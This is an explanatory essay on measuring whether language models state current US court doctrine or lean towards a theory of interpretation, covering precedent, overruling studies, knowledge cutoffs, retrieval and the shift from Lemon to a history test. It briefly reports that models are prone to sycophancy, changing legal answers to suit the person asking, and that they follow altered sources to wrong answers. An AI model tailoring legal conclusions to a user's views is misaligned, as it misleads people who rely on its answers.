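# Measuring the judicial philosophy of language models against current court doctrine

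## Theories of interpretation, binding law and what it means for a model to lean

Lawyers, judges and members of the public now put legal questions to large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these questions have a settled answer, while others have several defensible answers because judges and scholars disagree about how to read a constitution or a statute. A researcher may therefore test whether a model states current doctrine, meaning the rules and tests that courts must apply today, as set by the highest court with authority over the question. A researcher may also test whether the model has a jurisprudential leaning, meaning a consistent tendency to favour one theory of legal interpretation across questions where the theories give different answers.

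It is easy to confuse a model's judicial philosophy with outdated information about the law. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, ending the federal constitutional right to abortion. A chatbot that still affirms the right has misstated the law, but the mistake alone does not show whether the model leans towards the reasoning in *Roe* or is just out of date. Telling the two apart requires some background on how precedent works and on the theories of interpretation. Most of the research concerns US law, and so does what follows.

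### How precedent binds, and how it stops binding

American courts follow earlier decisions under a doctrine called stare decisis. *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* (Murrill, 2018), a report for the US Congress, distinguishes a vertical form of the doctrine from a horizontal one. Under the vertical form, a lower court must follow the decisions of higher courts in its jurisdiction, even if its judges disagree with them. These decisions are called binding precedents. Under the horizontal form, a court follows its own past decisions unless it finds a compelling reason not to. The Supreme Court has no court above it, so only the horizontal form applies there, and the justices treat it as a policy to weigh rather than a command. The binding part of an opinion is its holding, which is the part that was necessary to decide the dispute. Any other remark is dictum, which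 may persuade later courts but does not bind them.

A dispute over the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, illustrates the vertical form. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. Later justices narrowed the decision and, in dicta, doubted its reasoning. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any cause listed in the statute. A district court ordered her reinstatement, and the appeals court refused to suspend that order. The appeals judges thought the government had no chance of success because a Supreme Court precedent was directly on point, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Supreme Court then let the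 dismissal take effect while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan objected in a dissent that "until the deed is done, Humphrey's controls" (quoted in Good Morning America, 2025). On 29 June 2026, the Court held the protection unconstitutional by six votes to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's*.

A court overrules an earlier decision when it states that courts should no longer follow it. The Supreme Court says that disagreement with the old reasoning is not enough and that it needs a "special justification", or at least "strong grounds". In a 2018 case on union fees, the justices listed the factors they consider: the quality of the old reasoning, whether its rule is workable, whether it fits with related decisions, what has happened since, and how far people have relied on it. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the majority went through much the same list and counted every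 factor against *Humphrey's*. Murrill doubts that the list helps anyone predict an overruling, since the justices do not call it complete or explain how they weigh the factors. They do overrule readings of the Constitution more readily than readings of statutes. Congress can correct a misreading of a statute by amending it, but constitutional amendments have undone only five Supreme Court decisions.

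Overruling is uncommon but not rare. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* gives a Library of Congress estimate of 232 overruled cases between 1810 and 2020. The figure has to be an estimate because the Court does not always overrule a case expressly. The Constitution Annotated's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) acknowledges that readers must sometimes deduce an overruling from related decisions, and that opinions can differ on these. *Slaughter* may have overruled cases in both ways. *A President Unbound*, an article on the California Law Review's website, says it expressly overruled *Humphrey's* and effectively overruled other cases. Anyone who asks a model whether a case is still good law therefore has a clear answer key only for express overrulings.

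A holding can also outlast the legal test that came with it. *Roe* (1973) held that the Constitution protected a woman's choice to end a pregnancy before the fetus could survive outside the womb, and it set out a test that depended on the trimester. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the lead opinion kept the core of the holding but replaced the trimester test with one that asked whether a restriction placed an "undue burden" on the woman. A lawyer who recited the trimester test in 1993 was out of date, although the right had survived. Both the holding and the test rest on a judge's theory of interpretation, which is a view about what makes one reading of a legal text better than another. The theory is not binding. Two justices can sign the same opinion for different reasons, and a lower-court judge must apply a precedent even if they reject the theory behind it.

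### The theories

The main debate over interpreting the Constitution is between originalism, the view that a provision keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted, and living constitutionalism, the view that constitutional meaning can develop as society changes. The related debate over statutes is between textualism and purposivism. Textualists hold that a statute means what its words say, not what its drafters hoped to achieve. Purposivists give more weight to the problem the legislature set out to solve, and will read the words broadly or narrowly to serve that aim. The two debates overlap but are not the same. Justice Antonin Scalia, who was both a textualist and an originalist, once remarked that the Court had sometimes sanctioned a living Constitution but never a living United States Code.

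Formalism and legal realism instead concern how far rules settle cases. A formalist applies the stated rule or precedent and gives little weight to sympathy or consequences. Legal realists hold that judges' decisions also reflect fairness, policy and circumstance. Political scientists make a similar distinction. Rutkowski's *Constitutional Interpretation Styles of US Supreme Court Justices* contrasts a "legal model", on which judges are neutral arbiters who work from precedent, plain meaning and the lawmakers' intent, with an "attitudinal model", on which they decide according to their ideological values. The attitudinal model matches realism only roughly, because a judge who bends a rule out of pity for a widow need not be acting on ideology.

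Suppose police stop a car, arrest the driver and search the driver's phone without a warrant, finding photographs of stolen goods. A state statute allows officers to search "any container" in a stopped car. A textualist would probably conclude that the statute does not authorize the search, because nobody calls a phone a container. A purposivist might reply that a phone qualifies, because the legislature wanted officers to secure evidence before anyone could destroy it. The Fourth Amendment, adopted in 1791, forbids "unreasonable searches". According to one originalist account that Rutkowski reports, its framers worried about overly vague warrants and did not consider a search unreasonable merely because officers lacked a warrant. A living constitutionalist would say that police should need a judge's permission to open a phone, because it now holds most of a person's private life. In *Riley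 v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, and a formalist would apply that rule even if a thief went free. A realist would expect the photographs to lead some judges to find an exception.

The labels fit people less neatly than this suggests. Scalia, an originalist, joined the unanimous decision in *Riley*. In *Originalism Versus Living Constitutionalism*, Solum (2019) offers a reason an originalist could do so, which is that a fixed meaning does not entail a static doctrine. New facts such as the internet can call for new rules even when the meaning stays the same, and vague phrases rule out some outcomes without determining a single right one.

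Solum's main concern is that scholars do not agree on what the two terms mean. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines originalism by the intentions of the drafters, a version that most originalists gave up decades ago. The dominant form since the mid-1980s is based on the public meaning of the text, or what its words conveyed to readers when it was framed and ratified. Other self-described originalists rely on the interpretive methods of the founding period or on all the law then in force, and some still defend intentions. Paul Brest, who seems to have coined the term in 1980, defined it more loosely than any of them. Solum proposes to reserve the name for theories that share two claims. The Fixation Thesis is that the meaning of each provision was fixed when it was framed and ratified, and the Constraint Principle is that this meaning should constrain constitutional practice today. Most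 originalists accept both, but critics have offered narrower definitions that would exclude many of them.

Living constitutionalism is even harder to define. It includes the view that constitutional law develops case by case, as common law does, the view that judges should read the Constitution's broad phrases as moral principles, and many others. Some scholars who reject originalism also reject the label "living constitutionalism". In 1976 William Rehnquist, then an associate justice, distinguished a mild sense, in which the framers chose general language and left later generations to apply it, from a strong sense that frees judges from the framers' values. An originalist could accept much of the mild sense. Solum treats originalism and living constitutionalism as incompatible but not exhaustive, so a judge may belong to neither camp.

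He adds that "originalism" is used differently by scholars, by judges and in politics, where it is often a rhetorical flourish. Judges who call themselves originalists tend to give precedent more weight than the scholars do. This makes models harder to test, because the prompt "answer as an originalist" does not specify a version, and a model trained on political argument as well as law reviews could produce the rhetorical one. A grader who takes originalism to mean original public meaning would then mark down an answer about what James Madison wanted, even though that answer fits the *Oxford English Dictionary* definition.

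### Leaning and accuracy are separate axes

*Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the five-to-four decision that gave same-sex couples a constitutional right to marry, shows how a theory of interpretation can conflict with binding law. Many originalists think the case was wrongly decided. Justice Samuel Alito dissented from it, and in speeches published in 2026 he describes it as perhaps the decisive point in a turn against religious liberty. The decision is still binding, however, and The Advocate's *Samuel Alito blames marriage equality for America's 'decisive' turn 'against religious liberty'* (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Court declined to hear an appeal from Kim Davis, a former county clerk who had refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples. Even Alito, in remarks reported by Metro Weekly (2025), called *Obergefell* a precedent "entitled to the respect afforded by the doctrine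 of stare decisis" and said that he was not suggesting the Court overrule it.

Originalists differ about how much respect precedent deserves. Some hold that a justice should discard a precedent that conflicts with the original meaning, because keeping it would put the views of past justices above those of the people who ratified the text. Scalia was more accommodating. He doubted that the Fourteenth Amendment, as originally understood, applied the Bill of Rights to the states, but in a 2010 case on Chicago's handgun ban he accepted the long line of decisions saying that it did. He described stare decisis as a pragmatic exception to his philosophy, not a part of it. Other lawyers regard precedent as itself a source of constitutional meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *The Modes of Constitutional Analysis* gives their argument that decisions grounded in earlier, well-reasoned opinions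 are more legitimate. So if a model answers "What does the Constitution mean here?" with a list of Supreme Court holdings, it has stated the law correctly, but an originalist could still object that it has not answered the question. Asking "What rule must a court apply?" avoids this objection.

A model can therefore lean without misstating the law. It might report that *Obergefell* binds every court in the country, yet argue every time it is asked about same-sex marriage that the dissenters had the better argument. It can also misstate the law without leaning, for instance by giving the wrong vote or confusing two cases. Timing also matters, as in the FTC dispute. In early 2026, the statement that the President may dismiss an FTC commissioner at will was a forecast or an originalist's preference, but since 29 June it has been the law. An answer full of eighteenth-century history doesn't prove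 an originalist leaning either, because the Court sometimes makes history part of the test. Since 2022 it has judged church-state questions by historical practice and understanding, and a judge of any persuasion must now do the same.

### Where a model's legal knowledge comes from

Training adjusts a language model's internal numerical settings so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a very large body of text. That text can include court opinions, law-review articles, news reports and online arguments about judges. Developers then tune the model with sample answers and ratings of its replies, which affects its accuracy, its caution and its willingness to take a side. Some products add retrieval, in which software fetches documents, such as court opinions, and gives them to the model before it answers.

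Old doctrine may well outnumber new doctrine in the training text. *Humphrey's* was the law for ninety-one years, and judges, professors and students wrote about it as the law, while statements of the new rule as settled law date only from the summer of 2026. Documents also go out of date without being marked as outdated. Murrill's report uses *Casey* as a leading example of a precedent that the justices chose to keep, which was correct in September 2018 but wrong less than four years later. A model that reproduced the most common statement of a rule would often reproduce the superseded one. The new rule might still be the more common one in the text, since a famous overruling prompts a lot of commentary. Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right opinion, and a search for cases on dismissing FTC commissioners could easily return *Humphrey's*, from 1935.

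### Four explanations for one wrong answer

Suppose a user asks a model in December 2026 whether the President may dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause, and the model answers no. A test could be detecting at least four things: an error from relying on outdated law, a preferred method of interpretation, a political opinion, or a plain mistake.

A model makes an outdated-law error when it states as current a rule that the courts have overruled or abandoned. These errors should cluster where the law has changed, and most should disappear when the researcher gives the model the new opinion. If a model is only out of date, its errors should depend on when the law changed, not on which political side the change favored. *Obergefell* moved the law in a direction that liberals welcomed, and *Slaughter* in one that conservatives did, but the two cases are eleven years apart, so a fair comparison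 needs changes of about the same age.

Questions that the courts have left open are better for finding a model's preferred method of interpretation, because the model has no holding to recite and has to reason its way to an answer. For example, *Slaughter* did not settle whether the President may directly remove "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department. If the user names no method and the model's answers to many such questions consistently rest on founding-era practice, or consistently on the needs of modern government, the model has a leaning.

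Political opinion is the hardest to distinguish from method, because the two are correlated among real judges. To separate them for the Supreme Court, Rutkowski sorted thirty-seven justices by interpretive style, using newspaper editorials written before their confirmation, and then examined their votes in 341 search-and-seizure cases from 1946 to 2017. With ideology and experience as a prosecutor held constant, the odds of a vote for the government were nearly four times as high for justices of the "original intent" style as for those of the "living document" style, and nearly three times as high for textualists. This is some evidence that method has its own effect on votes. But the living-document group consists largely of justices whom scholars consider liberal, and one label per justice is a crude measure. For example, Rutkowski put Hugo Black in that group, although some observers called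 him a literalist, especially on free speech.

With a model, unlike a justice, a researcher can keep the legal question the same, change the President's party or the cause that stands to gain, and ask again. If the conclusion changes with the party, politics is affecting the answer, and the model's stated method probably isn't what determines it. If the model reasons the same way even when its method helps the other side, the method is determining the answer. The user's own politics should be left out of the prompt or kept constant, because models are prone to sycophancy and may change an answer to suit the person asking.

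Ordinary errors have no such direction. A model might cite a nonexistent case, attribute a dissent to the majority, or state that the President may now dismiss governors of the Federal Reserve at will. The last answer is wrong under both the old law and the new law, because the Court upheld the governors' protection on the same day it decided *Slaughter*. Such errors should appear as often on routine questions about filing deadlines as on contested ones, and they tend to change when someone rewords the question or asks it again.

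An answer can have more than one cause. A model not trained on *Slaughter* and a model tuned to distrust presidential power may both answer no, in nearly the same words. Giving each model the opinion can help distinguish them. The uninformed model should correct its answer without disputing the ruling. The other may state the new rule accurately but argue that the dissent was right, which shows a legal or political leaning rather than an error of law.

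## Do models know which precedents have been overruled?

A model can give an outdated answer about a precedent because its training text predates a later decision. It can also misunderstand how the later decision affected the precedent, even when given the opinion. Retrieval can supply the missing decision, but it does little for a model that cannot recognise an overruling when it reads one.

### Reading an overruling in the opinion

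Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognise an overruling. They took 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases, covering 1789 to 2025, from the Constitution Annotated's list. Each pair consists of an overruling decision and the case or cases it overruled. The list includes only express overrulings, so the answer key is clear. For each pair, they gave the model the full text of the later decision, including concurrences and dissents. The median text was 17,607 words long and the longest was 116,455.

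The test had three tasks. In the first, the model had to name every case that a decision had overruled, with no credit for a partial list. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the names with the answer key, and a human expert who checked a tenth of the responses agreed with GPT-4o 98% of the time. In the second task, the model was given both cases and had to answer true, false or unknown to the claim that the later one had overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always true. The third task used the reverse claim, that the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

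| Model | Names the overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The reversed claims are a weak test of reading because the prompt gave the year of each case, so a model could reject them from the dates alone. Qwen3 rejected 97% of the reversed claims but confirmed only 1% of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow logic and lack real legal comprehension. That seems too harsh on GPT-5, which confirmed 178 of the real overrulings and rejected every reversed one. But the test does not measure how often GPT-5 would report an overruling that never happened, since every pair in the confirmation task was genuine. A fuller test would add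 later decisions that only criticised the earlier case or distinguished it (held that it did not cover the facts at hand).

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made different kinds of errors. Of the 236 true overrulings, GPT-5 denied 55 and answered "unknown" to 3, while Gemini denied only 5 but answered "unknown" to 131. Gemini had correctly named the overruled case in 173 pairs when asked the open question, so in at least 73 pairs it found the right case in the opinion but then did not confirm it. Its 42% score therefore probably reflects caution more than poor reading. Caution is the safer fault for lawyers, because they would check after an "unknown" but might cite an overruled precedent in a brief after a confident "false".

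Some of the wrong names were incomplete answers. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions that had limited what a jury in a death-penalty case may hear about the victim, and one response gave only the more recent one. Other responses named a case that the opinion only mentions. When asked which case *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled, one model answered *Rogers v. Peck* (1905) instead of *Crain v. United States* (1896). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered *Miles v. Graham* (1925), which was decided eleven years after *Garland*. The same model rejected 92% of the reversed claims, so when a question tested little else, it could usually apply the rule that a case cannot overrule a later one.

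Models named the overruled case less accurately when the decisions were older. GPT-5 correctly named it in 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those before 1882, though the last group had only 17 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 75% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that archaic vocabulary and old citation styles are difficult for models trained mainly on modern text. Another possibility is that GPT-5 had less need to read the modern opinions, because its training text must have contained many statements that *Dobbs* overruled *Roe* and very few about *Garland* and *Crain*. The researchers did not ask the questions without supplying the opinion, so how many of the correct answers came from memory is unknown.

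The study covers only express overrulings by one court, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced the two leading models. The length of the opinions was probably part of the difficulty. The overruling task in *LegalBench* (2023), a widely used set of legal tests, supplied only a short excerpt and asked whether it overruled an earlier decision, so the model didn't have to search a long opinion.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested finer distinctions by having models classify how later US decisions had treated the precedents they cited, using 239 citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable label 79% of the time from five broad ones, and GPT-5-mini did so 68% of the time from a longer list. Much of that accuracy came from the most common label, which covered precedents that a court had distinguished or limited. Gemini identified 21 of the 30 precedents that had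 lost their force, for example by being overruled or reversed. These results can only be compared loosely with Zhang's, because Demir and Canbaz describe the model's input in one place as the paragraphs about the cited case and in another as the whole opinion.

Lawyers normally get this information from citators, commercial services such as Shepard's and KeyCite whose editors flag how later courts have treated a case. In a 2018 audit of three citators, Paul Hellyer found that they too missed or mislabelled a substantial portion of the negative treatments. Demir and Canbaz built their dataset from that audit.

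### Rulings that came after training

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked four models, including GPT-4, to give from memory the year in which the Supreme Court overruled each of 279 decisions. A trick version asked when the Court had overruled a case that it never overruled, and models often supplied a year anyway. Llama 2 mostly avoided this mistake, but only because it rejected nearly every premise, which made it less accurate on questions whose premise was true. Across all the questions about Supreme Court cases, errors were most common for the oldest and newest decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. The errors on new decisions are probably common because the training text contains so little about them yet.

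In spring 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and six colleagues at the University of Maryland gave their law school final exams to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. It earned three A+s and nothing below a B, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). The B was in administrative law, according to Brown's *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams* (2025).

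Under *Chevron* (1984), courts deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* on 28 June 2024. The product page for OpenAI's *o3* lists the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, as 1 June 2024, about four weeks before the ruling. The professors blamed o3's low grade on this gap.

Their explanation is plausible, but they did not report rerunning the exam with *Loper Bright* supplied, and a B is only one step below the B+ that o3 received on two other exams. o3 still passed comfortably, even though treating *Chevron* as good law in 2025 meant getting one of the central doctrines of the subject wrong. When the team repeated the experiment a year later with GPT-5.5, the grades ran from A+ to B+. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that they saw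 no clear improvement over o3 after allowing for *Loper Bright* and for another exam in which they had omitted part of the instructions.

A model's answers may not reflect that a precedent has been overruled, even if its training cutoff falls after the ruling. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, lists Anthropic's stated cutoff for Claude Opus 5.5 as 30 June 2026, one day after the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. The model's training data could include the opinion, but almost nothing that applies it.

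### Changed law, with and without retrieval

*CALRK-Bench* (2026) notes that most legal benchmarks treat the governing rule as fixed and measure only how well a model applies it. The 2026 experiments that vary the rule mostly concern statutes outside the United States, so they apply to American precedent only by analogy.

Nicolaysen asked models for figures in Norwegian law, such as tax rates, benefit amounts and age limits, as they stood on a given date. The answer key includes the earlier values of each figure, so outdated answers can be told apart from other errors. On 880 questions without retrieval, Opus 5.5 gave the right figure 47% of the time, an outdated figure 6.5% of the time, and some other wrong figure 46% of the time. Most of these other figures matched nothing in the recorded history of the provision. Outdated answers may well make up a different share of errors for famous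 precedents, since an exact sum in a tax table is harder to remember than the fact that *Roe* was overruled.

Another run tested whether models give more outdated answers about figures that changed after their training cutoff, as they should if missing training text is the cause. Pooled over five models, outdated answers were 18 percentage points more common for these figures than for those that changed earlier. But the recently changed figures also had more old values, so a random guess was more likely to match one. When Nicolaysen counted only the value immediately before the current one as outdated, the gap fell to 4 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

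*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) compared two models with and without retrieval on German statutes. The answers to its 115 questions depended on amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, later than either model's training data. In one question, a tenant emails a landlord in February 2025 to object to the end of a lease. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but since then an email has been enough.

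Each model answered from memory, with web search, and with retrieval limited to the version of a statute in force on the date of the facts. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40% of the time from memory, 47% with web search and 83% with the date filter. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 24% from memory, 63% with web search, and 83% or 87% with the filter, depending on how the software searched for provisions. When the researchers removed the filter for a subset of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, so accuracy depends on giving the model the right version of a statute, not just a relevant one.

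Many of the questions call for a yes or a no, and guessing would get about half of those right. Prior and colleagues designed the questions so that the old rule gives the wrong answer, so a score of 40% is what one would expect from a model that often applies the old rule with confidence. Neither model earned full marks for its reasoning on any question from memory, and with the date filter only about half the answers did. The memory scores may be somewhat too low, however. The prompt told the models to rely solely on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but the models received no texts in this condition, and Claude declined 22 times.

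A court generally judges a dispute under the statute in force when the events took place, even if the legislature has since replaced it. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts had applied the Civil Code of 2021 in half of them and the statutes it replaced in the other half. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the facts of sampled cases and asked them to list the governing provisions in the correct version. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the court's list, every model scored above 0.70 when the new Code applied and below 0.25 when the old statutes did.

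The models made this error despite knowing most of the relevant law. They scored at least 0.88 when asked whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute, and above 0.80 on the rules for when each applies. A hint about those rules raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 0.13 to about 0.50. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.02 without a hint and below 0.2 with one. American courts usually apply a new constitutional ruling to pending cases, so a US lawyer is more likely to run into this problem with amended statutes than with overruled precedents.

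As of the end of 2026, a model working from memory is unreliable on recently changed law, and retrieval corrects most of the wrong conclusions if the software selects documents by date. Selecting by date is harder with precedents. Each version of a statute has a start date and an end date, but an overruled opinion stays in the database unaltered, and someone has to record separately that it was overruled. At least one commercial research product has cited *Casey* as good law after *Dobbs*, even though it searches case law before answering. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a tool that does not search case law for this reason. It searches defenders' earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives, some of which carry alerts about overturned cases. The paper describes automatically detecting overturned cases as an unresolved problem.

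### When the supplied source is wrong

Retrieval works because models follow the text they receive, which becomes a weakness if the text is false or out of date. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit and the harm on the same questions. A model wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU legal acts in which one act affects the other, for instance by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. Models answered with no source, then with the two genuine acts, and then with copies altered to imply a wrong answer without stating it. The alterations changed details such as dates, exceptions or the relation between the acts. The prompt allowed the models to disregard any context that seemed misleading.

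GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered 62.6% of the questions correctly with no source, 92.5% with the genuine acts and 13.4% with the altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5%, 97.5% and 14.0% in the same three conditions. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the altered text was steering both models to wrong answers. Altering a fifth of the passages was enough to lower the score of the smaller GPT-OSS 20B to about 36%, compared with 88% on the genuine acts and 54% with no source.

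Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models give way more easily and that the problem is worse in law than in medicine, which they also tested. Their figures only partly support both conclusions. Llama 3.1 8B resisted better than the larger models, at 31.8%, but Qwen-3 4B did slightly worse than Qwen-3 8B. GPT-OSS 120B scored far higher on medical exam questions with altered context (54.8%) than on altered legal material, but four of the seven models scored lower on the medical material.

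It is also unclear what a model should do here. A lawyer who attaches a regulation and asks what follows from it wants an answer based on that regulation. If a model with a 2025 cutoff receives the opinion in *Slaughter*, it should trust the document over its training, in which *Humphrey's* still controls. If it instead receives *Humphrey's* from a search that returned the wrong case, it should doubt a document that matches its training. The model can't detect this problem from the text of *Humphrey's*, which was written in 1935, long before the Court's 2026 decision.

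## Church and state: testing models on a doctrine that changed in 2022

The First Amendment's Establishment Clause forbids laws "respecting an establishment of religion", and its Free Exercise Clause forbids laws prohibiting the free exercise of religion. For decades, courts decided most Establishment Clause disputes with a three-part test from *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971). In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Supreme Court said it had abandoned this test and told courts to look to history instead. It did not overrule the cases it had decided under the old test, so a model must distinguish what changed in the law from what stayed the same.

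No published study appears to have tested models directly on questions under either religion clause. The answer key for such a test would be harder to write than the one Zhang and colleagues took from a list of express overrulings. Most of the recent church-state rulings also moved doctrine in the same direction, so a model that is merely out of date will look as if it leans the other way.

### From *Lemon* to history

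*Lemon* concerned two states that helped private schools, many of them religious, pay for teaching secular subjects. The Court held that a law was constitutional only if it had a secular purpose, its main effect neither advanced nor inhibited religion, and it did not entangle the government excessively with religion. It struck down both programmes for failing the third requirement. From 1984, some justices recast the second requirement as an "endorsement test", under which a court asked whether a reasonable observer would think the government was endorsing religion.

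Results under *Lemon* were hard to predict. *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (Chen, 2022), an article that favours the historical approach, collects some of the odder ones. A state could lend pupils at religious schools textbooks but not maps, and could pay for their bus to school but not for a field trip to a museum. A nativity scene in a county courthouse was unconstitutional, but one displayed in a shopping district with reindeer and a Santa Claus house was allowed. This matters for testing models because a researcher can label an answer as outdated only if they know the correct answer under the old law, and with *Lemon* that was sometimes a guess even in 1990.

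The Court drifted away from the *Lemon* test long before it said so. In 1983, it upheld prayers at the opening of a state legislature because the practice dated back to colonial times, and it did not mention *Lemon*. It upheld prayers at town board meetings on similar grounds in 2014. In a 2019 case about a cross-shaped war memorial, six justices agreed that *Lemon* did not govern. By 2022, as Chen notes, the Court had not applied *Lemon* to an Establishment Clause case for almost two decades. The majority in *Kennedy* wrote that the Court had "long ago abandoned" the test, which leaves the date of the change unclear.

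A model trained on text up to 2021 could therefore have learned that *Lemon* was at serious risk of being discarded, and also that lower courts still applied it. The verb in the question matters too, because the *Kennedy* majority wrote "abandoned", and lawyers now cite a 2023 decision as recognising that *Lemon* has been "abrogated". If a researcher asks whether the Court has overruled *Lemon*, a careful model might answer "not in so many words", and a grader with a simple key would mark it wrong. Asking which test a court should apply today would be safer.

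The official replacement is the history-and-tradition test, which requires courts to interpret the clause "by reference to historical practices and understandings". The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court gave no instructions for applying the test and made little use of founding-era history in *Kennedy* itself. Most of the analysis was about whether anyone had been coerced into praying.

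### One coach, two tests

The two tests give different answers on the facts of *Kennedy*, where a lower court applied the old test and the Supreme Court applied the new one. Joseph Kennedy coached football at a public high school in Washington State. After games he knelt at the 50-yard line and said a short, quiet prayer, sometimes alone and sometimes with players who chose to join him. The school district told him to avoid any visible act that a reasonable observer might take as endorsing prayer. He refused, the district put him on leave, and he sued under the Free Exercise and Free Speech Clauses. The district argued that allowing the prayers would have violated the Establishment Clause.

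If the district had allowed the prayers, it would probably have met *Lemon*'s first and third requirements without much trouble. Letting staff have a private moment after a game has a plausible secular purpose and does not require the school to supervise anyone's religion. The case depended on the second requirement in its endorsement form, because Kennedy was at work, on the school's field, in front of its students. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded that an objective observer would think the district had endorsed his prayers if it let them continue, so on that view the district was right to stop him.

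The Supreme Court asked instead whether Kennedy had coerced students. It treated this as a historical question because it considered coercion one of the main features of the religious establishments that the framers wanted to prohibit. The majority found no evidence, apart from hearsay, that students had felt pressured to take part. The school did not broadcast the prayers or require anyone to attend them. Allowing the prayers would therefore not have violated the Establishment Clause, so the district could not use the clause to justify disciplining Kennedy.

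So judges found the same prayer unlawful when they asked how it looked, but lawful when they asked whom it pressured. A test question needs facts that lead to different results under the two tests. The coach would have failed both if he had ordered the team to kneel and passed both if he had prayed silently in his car, so a model's answers to those versions don't show which test it is using. A small detail can also remove the difference by accident. If a researcher adds that two players told the principal they joined in to keep their places on the team, that is evidence of coercion, and a model that finds a violation may be applying *Kennedy* correctly.

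A model's reasons are worth recording along with its conclusion. An answer that the coach may pray "because a reasonable observer would see private speech" reaches the current result by using the abandoned test, but a yes-or-no benchmark would give it full marks.

### What *Kennedy* left unsettled

A Supreme Court precedent that applies directly to a case binds lower courts until the Court overrules it, even if the Court has since rejected its reasoning in other cases. *Kennedy* removed a test that many earlier decisions relied on, and judges now disagree about whether those decisions are still good law.

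The sharpest disagreement is about the Ten Commandments. In *Stone v. Graham* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Kentucky law that required every public school classroom to display a copy, paid for with private donations. The Court held that the law had no secular purpose and so failed the first part of the *Lemon* test. In 2025 Texas passed a similar law, which requires a poster of at least 16 by 20 inches in each classroom. Schools can buy the posters with public funds or accept them as gifts.

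A group of Texas families sued. In April 2026 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the law in *Nathan v. Alamo Heights Independent School District*. The vote was nine to eight, according to Education Week (2026). The majority reasoned that *Stone* had "depended entirely on Lemon" and lost its authority when *Lemon* did. It then held that displaying a poster that students can ignore or laugh at without penalty is nothing like the coercion dissenters faced under the established churches of the founding era.

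A federal trial court in Arkansas reached the opposite conclusion about that state's classroom law. It held that *Stone* binds every lower court because the Supreme Court has never explicitly overturned it. The judge added that the *Kennedy* majority had cited with approval two other cases that relied on *Lemon*, so there was no reason to think the justices had "thrown the baby out with the bathwater". In a 2026 prison case, the Seventh Circuit similarly followed older decisions that it described as resting on *Lemon*, but a trial court in South Carolina refused to consider such decisions.

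The Arkansas court seems to have the stronger argument under the ordinary rules of precedent. The Kentucky and Texas laws are very similar, and the Fifth Circuit's approach would allow a lower court to disregard a Supreme Court decision whenever the Supreme Court changed its reasoning. The Fifth Circuit's best reply is that the Supreme Court has not only criticized *Lemon* but described it as abrogated, which leaves *Stone* with no independent reasoning to support it. Nine appellate judges accepted that argument, and their ruling is binding in three states. Chen predicted in 2022 that the historical approach would prove largely consistent with the Court's existing precedents, but *Stone* is an exception if the Fifth Circuit is right.

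Judges also disagree about what the historical inquiry involves. Some look for a practice from around the founding that resembles the one in dispute. Others use six "hallmarks" of an established church, such as compulsory attendance and punishment of dissenters, which Justice Neil Gorsuch listed in a separate opinion. The Fifth Circuit has done both. In a case about a judge who opened court sessions with prayer, it looked for similar historical practices and found some it thought close enough. In *Nathan*, it called the idea that a modern practice needs a founding-era tradition behind it "bizarre" and used the hallmarks. The choice can decide the case, because free public education hardly existed at the founding and so there is no tradition of classroom posters to find.

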